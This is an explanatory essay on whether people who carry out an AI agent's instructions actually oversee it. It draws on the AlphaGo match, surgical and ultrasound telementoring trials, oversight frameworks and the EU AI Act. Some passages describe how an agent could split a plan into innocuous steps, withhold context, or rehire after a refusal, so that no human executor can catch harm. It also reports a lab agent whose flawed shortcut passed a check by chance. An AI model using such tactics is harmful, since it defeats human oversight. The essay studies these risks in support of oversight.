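# When people carry out an AI's instructions without understanding them: how much oversight do they provide?

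## How an AI can direct a person to act for it

An AI system can act on the world by telling a person what to do. The system makes the decisions, and the person carries them out by doing physical tasks, reporting what they see or signing documents. People in this role vary widely in how well they understand the steps they carry out. Because a person takes every outward action, others may wrongly assume that a person is also overseeing what happens.

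A well-documented and harmless case comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against the South Korean professional Lee Sedol. AlphaGo could choose moves but could not place stones, so Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer, read its moves from a monitor and played them on the board, as Yonhap reported in *Korean Go master impressed by Google programmer playing for AI* (2016). Huang also relayed Lee's moves to the program, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016).

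Huang knew the game very well. Yonhap gave his rank as amateur 6-dan, and the American Go E-Journal's *Huge Audience Turns Out for AlphaGo Keynote at U.S. Go Congress* (2016) listed him one grade higher. He and his colleague David Silver had started AlphaGo as a two-man project in 2014. He was well qualified to judge AlphaGo's moves, but his job at the board was only to place its stones. Lee told Yonhap that Huang's expression never changed and that he neither drank water nor left for the restroom. Lee also described the match as "a two versus one game", counting Huang as part of the opponent.

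Some of the moves Huang placed for AlphaGo looked wrong to experts. The most famous is move 37 of the second game. The announcers thought Huang had made a mistake, as Jack Crosbie recounts in *The Strange Beauty of 'AlphaGo'* (2017), and one commentator double-checked his screens, according to Google Arts & Culture. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was covering the match in English, recalled in the American Go E-Journal that the move "really took me by surprise". Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. The move was apparently the turning point of the game, which AlphaGo won.

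Three days later, in the fourth game, AlphaGo fell behind and again played moves that looked strange. This time the moves were bad and lost points, as the British Go Association noted, and AlphaGo resigned. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 that let a group of its own stones die. The professional Fan Hui, in *Game 5*, his commentary on that game, asked whether this was another critical blunder. He then checked the program's data and found that its estimate of its winning chances had barely moved. Ten moves later the estimate was above 70%, and AlphaGo went on to win. Fan still called the exchange foolish by the ordinary human standard of looking for the best move.

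Huang placed one odd move that helped AlphaGo win a game, several that helped it lose another, and an odd exchange that did little harm. Even professionals stronger than Huang could not tell the good moves from the bad by how odd they looked, and Fan needed the program's internal figures to judge the exchange. If Huang had held back every stone that looked wrong to him, he might have prevented some of AlphaGo's errors in the fourth game, but he might also have blocked move 37. He had not been asked to screen the moves, and there was no need to because only a game was at stake.

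### Director, executor and owner

Three roles appear in the AlphaGo match. The *director* decides the steps and gives the instructions, and may be an AI system or a human expert. The *executor* is the person who physically or legally carries out the steps. The *owner* is the person or organisation that an AI system acts for. AlphaGo was the director, Huang the executor and DeepMind the owner. The connection between them was unusually close in Seoul, because Huang worked for DeepMind and had helped to build AlphaGo. It can be much weaker, as on RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents hire strangers who may see only one step of a larger plan.

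AlphaGo's makers chose Huang to act for it, and AlphaGo did nothing to obtain his help. An *AI agent*, by contrast, pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools, send messages or make payments. It can look for a person itself, and it may have several reasons to do so.

The most obvious reason for an AI to direct a person is that software has no body. It can control robots and laboratory instruments, and its connections to them are improving. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed a common driver layer through which AI agents could find and operate many kinds of programmable device. Zhu and Cai (2026) discuss the preview in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. They conclude from their review of the field that robotics and self-driving laboratories have been shown to be feasible within limits, but that machines have not yet been shown to work reliably unattended in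 open surroundings. Physical systems misread their sensors, move inaccurately and wear out, and some of their mistakes cannot be reversed. A person can also enter and act in a building that has no programmable devices.

A person can also report things that no connected sensor detects, such as whether a shop is actually open, a parcel is damaged, or a room smells of gas. In these cases the AI agent needs information more than action, though one errand often involves both.

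An AI agent may also need a person for their identity or legal standing. Banks, phone companies and government offices often require an identity document and a face that matches it. A contract requires a party that the law recognises, and a regulated job requires someone who holds the licence. Better robots would reduce the need for human hands and senses, but they would not remove these requirements, which come from rules about who may act. An agent that runs into such a rule has to stop, find a way round it, or find a person who qualifies.

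The executor is hard to place in existing accounts of who controls an AI system. Zhu and Cai distinguish the user or institution that gives a system its objective and authority, the human operator who may approve, monitor or take over on behalf of that user or institution, and the people affected by the results. An executor may not have set the objective or been asked to monitor anything. Yet the outcome depends on what the executor does, and some of the results may affect the executor too.

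### Approval, advice and assignment

People use "human in the loop" to describe several arrangements that have little in common except that a person is involved. Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to handle its invoices, and an invoice arrives.

In the first arrangement, *approval*, the AI agent prepares the bank transfer but makes it only after the bookkeeper presses a button. The bookkeeper's only task then is to decide whether the payment should go through. Bookkeepers may not do this well, and Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. But this decision is at least the right task for an overseer, and the bookkeeper knows that it is theirs to make.

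When an AI gives *advice*, by contrast, the person starts the exchange and chooses the question. The bookkeeper asks a chatbot whether the invoice looks genuine, reads the answer and decides whether to pay. The bookkeeper knows what the payment is for and can ask somebody else.

In *assignment*, the AI agent sends the bookkeeper a message with instructions to take a form to the bank before three o'clock and pay a specified amount into a specified account. The message presents the task as a trip to the bank. The agent has chosen the step, its timing and its place in a sequence that the bookkeeper may never see. It could equally have sent the message to a stranger, who would know even less.

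An executor who has been assigned a step has, in one respect, a stronger veto than the person who presses the approval button. An approval gate is software, which can have faults or be set to let small payments through. If an executor who was told to deposit money stays at home, nobody deposits it, at least until the AI agent finds someone else. But the executor, unlike the approver, has not been asked to judge the step. The executor also often lacks the approver's information and may have very little to judge the step by.

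Assignment is therefore the case in which a person's presence is most likely to suggest more oversight than it provides. Some advice creates the same problem. Someone who asks a chatbot how to replace a fuse box might follow the answer line by line without knowing why any wire goes where it does. They are formally free to reject each step but have no grounds for doing so. Zhu and Cai's scale of delegated authority places recommendation at the bottom, below reversible action under approval and well below direct action. That ordering makes sense if the recipient can evaluate the recommendation, but if they will carry out whatever the system recommends, its recommendations change the world about as much as direct actions would.

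### Telementoring as the nearest human parallel

AI agents that assign steps to people are new, so there is little research on them. Medicine has a much older version of this arrangement, in which a human expert gives the instructions. In *telementoring*, an expert elsewhere guides a less experienced person through a procedure live, using sound, video or drawn marks. *Educational value of surgical telementoring* (Butt and Augestad, 2021) traces reports of its use in teaching to the 1960s and quotes a definition from a society of American gastrointestinal surgeons that pairs an expert "mentor" with a learner, the "mentee".

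The set-up is simple in keyhole surgery, because the surgeon already works from a camera image. The mentor sees the same live picture and can often switch to a second camera that shows the room. The mentee hears the mentor's instructions through a headset or loudspeakers. Loudspeakers can be distracting, as Butt and Augestad remark, but they bring everyone in the operating room into the conversation. When words are not enough, the mentor asks the mentee to pause, freezes a frame of the video and draws on it, for example to mark where to cut or which area to avoid. Because the signal lags, the two need to agree beforehand on how they will talk.

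In telementoring, the mentor never touches the patient, which separates it from other kinds of remote surgery with similar names. Yadav, Balkhy and Gundeti (2026), in *From the operating room to the cloud*, complain that writers use these names interchangeably, and propose a six-level scale instead. At the first level, an audience only watches the operation. At the second and third, which they call tele-proctoring and tele-mentoring, a distant expert guides an operating surgeon who keeps hold of the instruments. Both are telementoring in the broad sense. At the fourth level, the distant surgeon controls a robot for part of the operation, and at the fifth, for all of it. In May 2026, a surgeon in Guyana operated in this way on a patient in India, nearly 20,000 km away. At the sixth level, a machine carries out parts of the operation itself while a human supervises.

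Spoken and visual guidance from a remote surgical mentor can tolerate a delay of up to about 400 to 500 milliseconds, according to Yadav and colleagues, whereas direct control of the instruments typically requires 200 to 300 milliseconds or less. A surgeon controlling a robot remotely needs it to reproduce each movement promptly. A mentor relies on another person to understand each instruction and turn it into a movement, and that person could object before the instruction affects the patient.

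The ladder's six rungs run from human guidance to machine action under human supervision, but none has a machine giving instructions while a human does the cutting. The closest well-studied arrangement is telementoring, in which a remote director sees only what a camera or a description conveys, and the person carrying out the instructions is physically present but knows less. Clinicians have tested this arrangement, including in trials that put complete beginners under a remote expert's direction.

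Telementoring differs from an AI agent directing a person, and most of the differences make telementoring less worrying. Butt and Augestad describe how telementoring programmes select mentors, who must prove that they excel at the particular operation and show that they can teach it. An AI agent may be superb at one step of a job and poor at the next, and the executor may have no way to tell which step they are on. Mentor and mentee also both want the patient to do well, and the mentor wants the mentee to learn enough to manage alone one day. An AI agent that hires a person for an errand has no need to teach them anything, and it may have a goal that they would not share and may never be told.

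Remote surgery and direction by an AI also differ in who answers for the result. In surgery, both the mentor and the surgeon holding the instruments are identifiable, licensed professionals with reputations to lose. Even there, responsibility becomes less clear as the expert moves further away. Yadav and colleagues describe each step up their ladder as a transfer of accountability away from the bedside, and find that health systems treat licensing and liability inconsistently once a distant surgeon takes the controls. An AI agent has no licence to lose, and the person carrying out its instructions may be unable to identify its owner.

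Mentees in formal programmes also have more relevant training than ordinary people. Butt and Augestad stress that a participant "is not a pure novice". Entrants need specified surgical skills, a post at an accredited institution and a letter of support from their hospital. Such a surgeon has some chance of recognising a dangerous instruction, and has professional reasons to speak up. Someone an AI agent has hired for an afternoon may have neither. Evidence from trained mentees therefore probably overstates how much an untrained executor would catch, so the trials with beginners are more relevant.

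Because a vetted mentor is right nearly all the time, good results in the telementoring trials mainly show that a competent director can work through another person. They are much weaker evidence of what that person does when an instruction is wrong. That requires other evidence, including experiments in which somebody gave bad instructions on purpose. Huang's case doesn't settle the matter either, since he placed AlphaGo's losing moves on the board along with its winning ones, and nobody had given him the job of telling them apart. It remains an open question whether having a person carry out an AI's instructions means that a person is also checking them.

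## What a person needs in order to oversee the instructions they follow

Oversight is the ability and readiness to recognise that a process is going wrong and to stop or correct it in time. A person can be present, or have "supervisor" in their job title, without providing it. Aja Huang, for example, placed all of AlphaGo's stones, but screening them was not his job. But someone with no official role who spots a fault and stops it has overseen the process, at least on that occasion.

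Researchers who study human oversight of AI often use "oversight" to mean a role, and then ask what makes someone effective in it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence it. They take the main purpose of supervision to be reducing risk, and propose four conditions for doing that reliably. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet all four.

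### Two lists of conditions

The first condition is *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone supervising a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a broken stop button or actions that are ignored by default in the workplace.

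*Epistemic access* means that the person knows enough about the situation to decide what to do. They need to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they could intervene and what would happen if they did, but they can be unsure about much else. *Self-control* means that they can choose any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, as can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means that they want to reduce the risks while giving other people's interests their proper weight. Someone who doesn't care, or who wants the harm to happen, is not an effective overseer however much they know.

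Oversight can be more or less effective, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective it must be in a given setting. They also point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An executor who had no way of knowing that a step was harmful therefore could not have overseen it and, for the same reason, is not morally responsible for letting it through. Legal responsibility may differ, and Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their account as a legal one.

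In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These findings are about how people felt, so they don't show how well anyone would have caught an error.

The second list comes from *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which is based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. The paper concludes that an overseer needs *knowledge* of what a system can and cannot do, *observation* of what it is doing, *control* over how it behaves, and *timely intervention* when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. The builders of the agents in the study had put most effort into intervention and less into knowledge and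 observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

One of the laboratory's tests shows why observation matters. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's readings and then averaged across the group. Instead it picked one fly to represent the group. By chance that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the agent's final figures fell within the permitted margin and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. They found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

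Those scientists knew the method and had the whole record. An executor may see only one step, without the plan or the result. Even a full record might not help much, because it can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

Both lists require knowledge and power, and neither allows one to make up for the other. Only Sterz and colleagues include a condition about intentions. Passi and Singh probably omit it because they are writing about users who gave the agent its goal and want it to succeed. A person hired to carry out a step did not set the goal and may be paid only for completing the step. Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar conflict for a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also guard against unfair hiring. *Design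 Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts their four conditions and suggests that a satisfying, well-designed job makes good intentions more likely, but it would be hard to design a twenty-minute errand that way.

### What EU law requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act turns similar ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI intended for listed uses in areas such as employment, education and the administration of justice. The European Commission's *Article 14* says a high-risk system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must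 also be able to override the output and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The Act requires all this only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers (the people or organisations that use a system under their own authority) to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Recital 73*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator.

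Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

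Even then, a hired executor would probably not count as an overseer. The duties arise only if the AI agent is high-risk, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk. They also judge the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to run largely without people. An agent that sends somebody to collect a second-hand table may well not be high-risk. If its owner is a private person who wants the table at home, Article 26 doesn't apply to them either, because the Act's definition of a deployer, quoted by the German engineering association VDE, excludes personal, non-professional use.

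An AI agent that chooses which people to hire is more likely to be high-risk. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems in employment include a platform's tool for ranking self-employed people who offer to do tasks, because the ranking affects who gets work. The same reasoning could apply to software that picks executors. But the overseer would then be whoever checks the software's choices for the deployer. The executor would be someone the system makes decisions about, and Article 26 gives such people a right to be told about the system but no role in supervising it.

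A deployer could assign oversight to the executor as well, but would then have to ensure that this person had the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26 requires. That would be hard to do for a stranger hired for an afternoon. An owner also could not avoid the high-risk category by having a human carry out the steps. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect classification under the Commission's draft guidelines.

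### Noticing, refusing and taking effect

Suppose a director, human or AI, gives an executor a wrong instruction that would cause harm. The executor's oversight prevents the harm only if three things happen in time. The executor must notice that the instruction is wrong. They must then refuse, which means questioning the instruction and not carrying it out. Finally, the refusal must work, meaning that the harm does not happen by another route.

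The conditions from research and law fit these links fairly well:

| What has to happen | Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executor notices | Epistemic access | Knowledge, observation | Ability to understand, monitor and interpret the system; awareness of automation bias |
| The executor refuses | Self-control, fitting intentions | No separate condition | Authority and support |
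| The refusal takes effect | Causal power | Control, timely intervention | Ability to override the system and halt it safely |

The row on refusing has the least support. Passi and Singh and the Act deal mainly with whether an overseer can find a fault and act on it, and much less with whether they will. It may be reasonable to assume that a trained employee whose job is to intervene will do so, but this is less safe to assume of someone who took on the work to carry out instructions. The best evidence about such people comes from experiments on obedience.

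The links also have to be measured in order. If most people never noticed anything wrong with an instruction, the share who refused it is a poor measure of willingness to refuse. Likewise, the effect of a refusal can only be tested after someone refuses. With a figure for each link, researchers can estimate how often the whole chain would hold.

A person also has to be selective about which instructions they refuse. An executor who refused every instruction would never carry out a harmful one, but they would not be overseeing anything, because their refusals would not depend on whether the instructions were wrong. Refusing a correct instruction is a *false stop*. A good overseer makes some false stops but is much more likely to refuse a wrong instruction than a correct one.

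### What an executor may supply instead

A person who carries out an AI's instructions can make harm less likely without noticing or refusing anything. Suppose an AI agent that manages a block of flats hires someone to open a valve in the boiler room.

On arriving, the executor may report that a gauge reads unusually high or that the room smells of gas, and the agent may change its plan. Such reports can be very valuable. But if the executor passes on a reading without knowing what it means, the agent is still the one judging the situation, and the report helps only if the agent interprets it correctly and is trying to avoid the harm.

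The executor also causes delay. Software could open a connected valve in a second, while a person may need an hour to get there. In that hour the building's owner might see the message and cancel the job. But the delay is useless if nobody is watching, and the executor on the bus isn't. Passi and Singh want more friction in the work of AI agents, by which they mean deliberate points at which people can inspect, contest, redirect or halt what an agent is doing. A slow journey to the boiler room is friction only in the ordinary sense, because it allows time for oversight but doesn't supply anyone to do it.

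After the job, the executor may sign a maintenance log, which identifies someone to hold liable but does not help the executor understand what the valve is for. Passi and Singh use the terms "moral crumple zone" and "liability sponge" for people who take the blame for failures that others shaped. Sterz and colleagues think that accountability can make people more attentive, but that it can also discourage them from overriding a system if they would then have to justify doing so.

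The executor may also fail through lack of skill, for instance because they cannot loosen the valve. Such failures are easy to mistake for oversight because they can stop a harmful step. Suppose an AI agent gives 100 instructions, five of them harmful, and a clumsy executor fails at one step in five regardless of what the step is. On average, they will block one harmful step and 19 harmless ones. Harmful steps make up 5% of those blocked, the same share as among all the instructions, so the failures carry no information about which steps were wrong.

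Now suppose that a more knowledgeable executor stops three of the five harmful steps and two of the harmless ones. This person prevents three times as much harm as the clumsy executor and blocks only five steps in total, 60% of which are harmful. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how knowledge helps an executor tell harmful steps from harmless ones. A clumsy executor fails at steps because they are difficult, and so blocks harmful steps at a higher rate only if those happen to be harder. Clumsiness can also cause harm, since someone who can't manage the right valve may open the wrong one.

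Lack of skill still offers some protection. If someone tries to follow an AI's directions for making something dangerous, everyone else is better off if they fail. But that protection weakens as AIs get better at guiding unskilled people, whereas someone who understood the purpose of the instructions could refuse even a step they were able to perform perfectly.

### Three hard cases

During the Second World War, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium for the first atomic bomb with machines called calutrons. The plant trained young women, many of them just out of high school, to watch meters and turn knobs to keep the readings within set limits. Their supervisors did not tell them what the machines were making, and most found out only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Kenneth Nichols, the army officer in charge of the district, later recalled that the operators won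 a production race against the scientists who had developed the machines. By his account, the scientists lost time investigating the causes of small movements on the dials.

The operators oversaw their own step of the work, noticing when a reading drifted and correcting it. But they could not oversee the project, because no reading on the panel indicated what the uranium was for. An operator could have left her job, but she had no way of knowing whether the purpose of the work gave her a reason to. Her leaving would have had little effect, since the plant had more than a thousand calutrons and could train a replacement. A person can therefore oversee a step competently without overseeing the plan it belongs to at all. Nichols's story is only an anecdote, but it also suggests why a director might prefer people who follow instructions without asking questions.

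In May 2022, the pilot of a small plane fell ill on the way to Florida, and Darren Harrison, a passenger who had never flown a plane, took the controls. When asked for his position, he could say only that he saw the coast of Florida ahead. Robert Morgan, an air traffic controller who also taught flying, guided him by radio to a safe landing at Palm Beach. Morgan had never flown that model, so he used a printed picture of its cockpit.

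Harrison had full causal power, since his hands were on the controls. His intentions were as good as could be expected, since his own life was at stake, and he had enough self-control to follow a long series of instructions. But he lacked epistemic access. By his own account, he had pulled the plane out of a dive before he reached a controller, so he could recognise an obvious danger. He would probably have questioned an instruction to point the nose at the sea, but he would not have recognised a slightly wrong speed or flap setting. Someone can therefore meet three of the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues almost perfectly and still be unable to catch most errors.

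Refusing would not have made Harrison safe either. If the person in the boiler room walks away, the valve stays closed, which may be safe. But Harrison was in a plane whose pilot had collapsed, and it would have crashed if he had done nothing. He could refuse any instruction, but he would have needed a better one to prevent harm. This is why Article 14 requires a stop procedure to end in a safe state, and why a definition of oversight has to include correcting a process as well as stopping it.

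A courier can easily refuse to deliver a sealed parcel, losing only one fee, but can't see the contents to judge whether to refuse. A leak, a strange smell or an evasive sender might suggest a problem, but a well-packed parcel of stolen documents would look like any other. If the courier does refuse, the sender can call another one, so the refusal may only delay the delivery.

The courier's position changes if they report the parcel to the police, because the police can open and hold it. An X-ray operator at a sorting depot spends much less time with the parcel than the courier does but provides much more oversight of its contents. The operator can see inside the parcel, has rules about what to look for and has the authority to keep it off the van.

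### What the executor's veto can reach

A defender of human executors could reply that this standard is too high. Even an executor who understands nothing about the plan can still refuse to act, as the bookkeeper could by staying home instead of going to the bank. The executor also has ordinary moral sense, which the defender would say software lacks. People know without training that they shouldn't poison someone or lock a child in a car, and they may feel uneasy about an instruction before they can explain why. If a plan needs fifty people, each of them has a chance to object or tell someone else. On this view, replacing the executor with a robot would remove a safeguard that has always limited what anyone can do by giving orders.

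Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the risk at hand, and for some risks common sense is enough. A person told to empty a drum of chemicals into a river, for example, can see that this would be harmful. Even someone who understands nothing else about the task can prevent the harm if the step is obviously wrong, only they can carry it out, and leaving it undone is safe. A machine that simply executes commands would provide no comparable check. This does not establish whether most people would refuse.

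The veto is much less effective when a step is wrong because of its context. Paying money into an account looks the same whether the account belongs to a supplier or a fraudster. Buying a chemical, photographing a side entrance and renting a van may each be harmless alone and dangerous only together. If fifty people each see one such step, any of them could refuse, but perhaps none would have a reason to. People need the relevant context to recognize that a step is wrong, and a director can leave it out, either on purpose or because nobody thought to pass it on.

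An executor can always refuse to carry out a step, but the AI agent may then give the same job to someone else. If it does, the executor's veto over the plan as a whole is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Fifty refusals would seriously obstruct the plan, but one refusal followed by one acceptance only delays it. An executor who is worried by an instruction can do more by telling the AI agent's owner than by just refusing, provided that they can find out who the owner is and that the owner did not want the harm.

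## How novices perform when a remote expert directs them

An executor who cannot judge a director's plan may still carry it out very well. Telementoring trials with people who had little or no training in the task give some idea of how well. The tasks ranged from emergency surgery on mannequins to ultrasound scans by people who had never held a probe.

### Emergency procedures by non-specialists

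One of the most daunting tasks was stopping a massive bleed from the liver, which a surgeon can do by opening the abdomen and packing sponges around the organ. In *The marriage of surgical simulation and telementoring for damage-control surgical training* (2015), 12 military medical technicians attempted this on a lifelike mannequin that bled water. After a briefing, seven had live guidance from a remote trauma surgeon and five did not. Six qualified surgeons did the same task for comparison. The researchers hypothesized that a remote mentor could guide motivated but surgically inexperienced first responders through such operations, according to ISRCTN's *Telemedicine for the remote mentoring of damage control surgery*, an entry in a register of clinical trials.

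The technicians managed the packing, but the guidance did not reduce the simulated blood loss. Fluid loss was significantly higher for the mentored technicians than for the surgeons, both in total and in four of the operation's six stages. For the unmentored technicians, it did not differ significantly from either group. One group had only five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference in either direction, and it doesn't show that mentoring made anyone worse. It also doesn't support the idea that the technicians needed the mentor, because those who had only the briefing completed the task too.

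Mentoring made the technicians significantly more confident and lowered their physiological stress, according to Kirkpatrick, McKee and colleagues (2017) in *The Damage Control Surgery in Austere Environments Research Group (DCSAERG)*, a summary of the group's research. They think this may help people who are not doctors to attempt a frightening but life-saving operation. *Tele-mentored damage-control and emergency trauma surgery* (Dawe, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2018) describes a smaller pilot in which military medical officers who were not surgeons performed three emergency procedures on live-tissue models, including opening the chest. The officers had no teaching beforehand, but they completed every procedure with a mentor on a phone or tablet and were more willing to perform such procedures afterwards.

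This effect is less reassuring for oversight. In the liver trial, confidence rose with no measured improvement in blood loss. A calm expert on the line may make people readier to take a drastic step even if the step is wrong, though neither study tested this.

Guidance made a clearer difference to performance in a trial of leg fasciotomy, an operation that relieves dangerous pressure by cutting open the tough tissue around the muscles. In *Telementoring in Leg Fasciotomies via Mixed-Reality*, Rojas-Muñoz, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) had six medical students and 14 residents (doctors in specialist training) operate on cadaver legs. Half consulted a manual beforehand and then operated without guidance. The other half wore a headset called STAR. A distant surgeon drew on a live video of the leg, and the headset displayed the drawing as if it lay on the skin.

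An expert surgeon on site counted how many of 11 possible errors each participant made. Participants with the headset averaged 0.6 errors, and those without it averaged 1.8. The difference was much larger among the medical students, who averaged 0.3 errors with the headset and 2.7 without it. Each group had only three students, so the totals were one error and eight errors. The residents averaged 0.7 and 1.4, which was not a significant difference. The groups were tiny, but the pattern makes sense because guidance should help most when the people following it know least, though they are also the least able to tell whether it is any good.

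The STAR researchers also ran a trial of emergency airway surgery, in which the operator cuts into the front of the neck so that the patient can breathe. In *Evaluation of an augmented reality platform for austere surgical telementoring* (Rojas-Muñoz, Lin and colleagues, 2020), first responders operated on a patient simulator amid smoke and gunfire noise. Each participant did the operation twice, once with spoken guidance alone and once with the headset as well. The participants were not complete beginners, since some had done this operation up to seven times in training. The trial had no unguided condition. One person operated without guidance because of a logistical error, and the researchers discarded that person's data, leaving 19 participants.

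Surgeons watching on site judged that 89% of the operations with the headset met the critical criteria for success, compared with 63% of those with speech alone. The operations took about four and a half minutes with either method. With speech alone, the mentors could not see the operation and relied on the first responders to describe its progress. With the headset's video, they corrected each participant four times on average. One mentor told a participant who seemed to have finished to check for breath sounds on both sides of the chest.

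Participants also used the video link to ask for instructions or confirmation about five times per operation. One asked, "Should I make the incision longer?" Such a question may provide a little oversight, because it could lead the mentor to notice their own mistake, but the participant is still leaving the decision to the mentor.

The largest benefit came in a 2024 trial of intensive care by Pamplin, Veazey and colleagues, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Telementoring during Resource-Limited Patient Care Simulation*. Clinicians with little experience of critically ill patients took charge of a simulated patient with severe pneumonia and failing lungs, in an imaginary remote clinic with one clinician and a non-medical assistant. Eleven had a remote expert to help them and 12 did not.

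The mentored clinicians completed 91% of the expected tasks and procedures, compared with 42% for those working alone. The simulated patient survived in nine of the 11 mentored cases and two of the 12 others. But the mentored clinicians took about 22 minutes to make an opening in the chest wall, ten minutes longer than those working alone.

Both groups reported similar workload, stress and sense of personal ownership of the patient's care. The participants were clinicians, who may have had good reason to feel responsible, but the result suggests that people can feel as much in charge when an expert guides them as when they work alone. An executor's sense of being in charge is therefore weak evidence that they are overseeing the director.

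### Ultrasound by people who had never done it

In ultrasound, the person on the spot comes closer to only following instructions, because a remote expert can see the image and needs that person mainly to hold the probe. Ramsingh, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility Evaluation of Commercially Available Video Conferencing Devices*, recruited 21 undergraduates with no medical training. The students spent eight minutes learning to use the equipment and received a page of pictures showing where to place the probe and what a good image looked like. The researchers taught them nothing else about anatomy or interpreting the images, because they wanted to see whether an expert could guide a true novice.

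Each student then scanned the heart, lungs and abdomen of a healthy young man. An anaesthesiologist in another room watched through a camera in the student's glasses, saw the ultrasound screen on a second video link, and told the student how to move the probe. The anaesthesiologist also decided when each view was finished, with a limit of five minutes. The images were good enough to interpret in 90% of the heart scans, 95% of the lung scans and 87% of the abdominal scans. The three scans together took eight and a half minutes on average.

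The students rated how easy the commands were to follow, and the median score was five out of five. Nobody tested whether they knew what they were looking at, and they didn't need to know to carry out the procedure. If the anaesthesiologist had guided them to the wrong organ, their best chance of noticing would have been to compare the screen with the pictures on the handout.

Firefighters did similarly well when looking for internal bleeding. The trial *Adding remote ultrasound "knobology" control to remote just-in-time telementored trauma ultrasound* (ISRCTN, 2015) enrolled 101 firefighters with no experience of ultrasound. They scanned a model of a body while remote experts watched their hands and talked to them. The researchers knew the correct answer because they controlled whether the model contained added fluid. Kirkpatrick and colleagues report that the examinations were 97% accurate.

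The trial varied whether the remote expert could also control the ultrasound machine's settings. Earlier work had suggested that this would be better than leaving the settings to an inexperienced user. Expert control makes sense if the aim is a good scan, but it leaves the user with less to decide. An AI agent's developers might make similar changes for equally good reasons, and each would reduce how much the person carrying out the agent's instructions needs to understand.

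Heinemann, Seitz and colleagues (2026) divided the work even more sharply in *Teleguided Point-of-Care Ultrasound for Fluid Assessment in Geriatric Inpatients*. After about an hour of training, two nurses and two final-year medical students scanned a large vein near the heart in 30 elderly hospital patients while a cardiologist watched remotely. The nurses and students only positioned the probe, while the cardiologist took all the measurements and interpreted the images. In 80% of the 60 scans, the width was within two millimetres of the one the cardiologist later measured in person.

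Novices directed by a remote expert can obtain adequate ultrasound images almost as often as specialists. In *Feasibility of Remote Real-Time Guidance of a Cardiac Examination Performed by Novices* (Mai, Ahn and colleagues, 2013), three trainees scanned 27 people under the direction of an off-site cardiologist. The trainees obtained adequate views 90% of the time, compared with 96% for professional sonographers, a statistically significant difference.

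None of these four ultrasound studies compared guided novices with unguided ones, so they can't show how much the guidance helped. To decide how many students to recruit, Ramsingh and colleagues assumed that novices would get 40% of the images right without help, but they didn't test this. Still, it would be surprising if people who had never held a probe could reliably find these views unaided.

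The ultrasound results, together with the fasciotomy and intensive care trials, are good evidence that a competent director can get an unskilled person through a task they would otherwise do badly or not at all. The liver trial indicates that this won't hold for every task. The samples were mostly small, and many participants had some medical training. But someone who doesn't understand a task can clearly still carry it out usefully, provided that the director can see what is happening and describe the next step.

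### Surgeons in training

Research on telementoring has mostly involved people who already know something about surgery. In *Telementoring of surgeons*, Erridge, Yeung and colleagues (2019) reviewed 66 studies across several specialties. According to Yadav and colleagues' summary, they concluded that remote mentoring was about as safe and effective as having the mentor in the room, although most of the studies had weak designs. A second review, which included only direct comparisons of remote and in-person mentoring, found similar complication rates and operating times.

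In the pilot study *Smart glasses-assisted telementoring in inguinal hernia repair* (Carruezzo, Goglia and colleagues, 2026), three residents performed 45 hernia operations on real patients. Each resident did five operations with no mentor, five with a mentor at the table and five with a remote mentor who saw the operation through the resident's glasses. The residents gave the local anaesthetic correctly in 27% of operations with no mentor, 80% with a mentor present and 93% with a remote mentor. They were also better at isolating the spermatic cord when they had a mentor. Most other steps went well in all three groups, so any benefit from mentoring on those steps was hard to measure. Remote mentoring lengthened the average operation from about 45 minutes to an hour.

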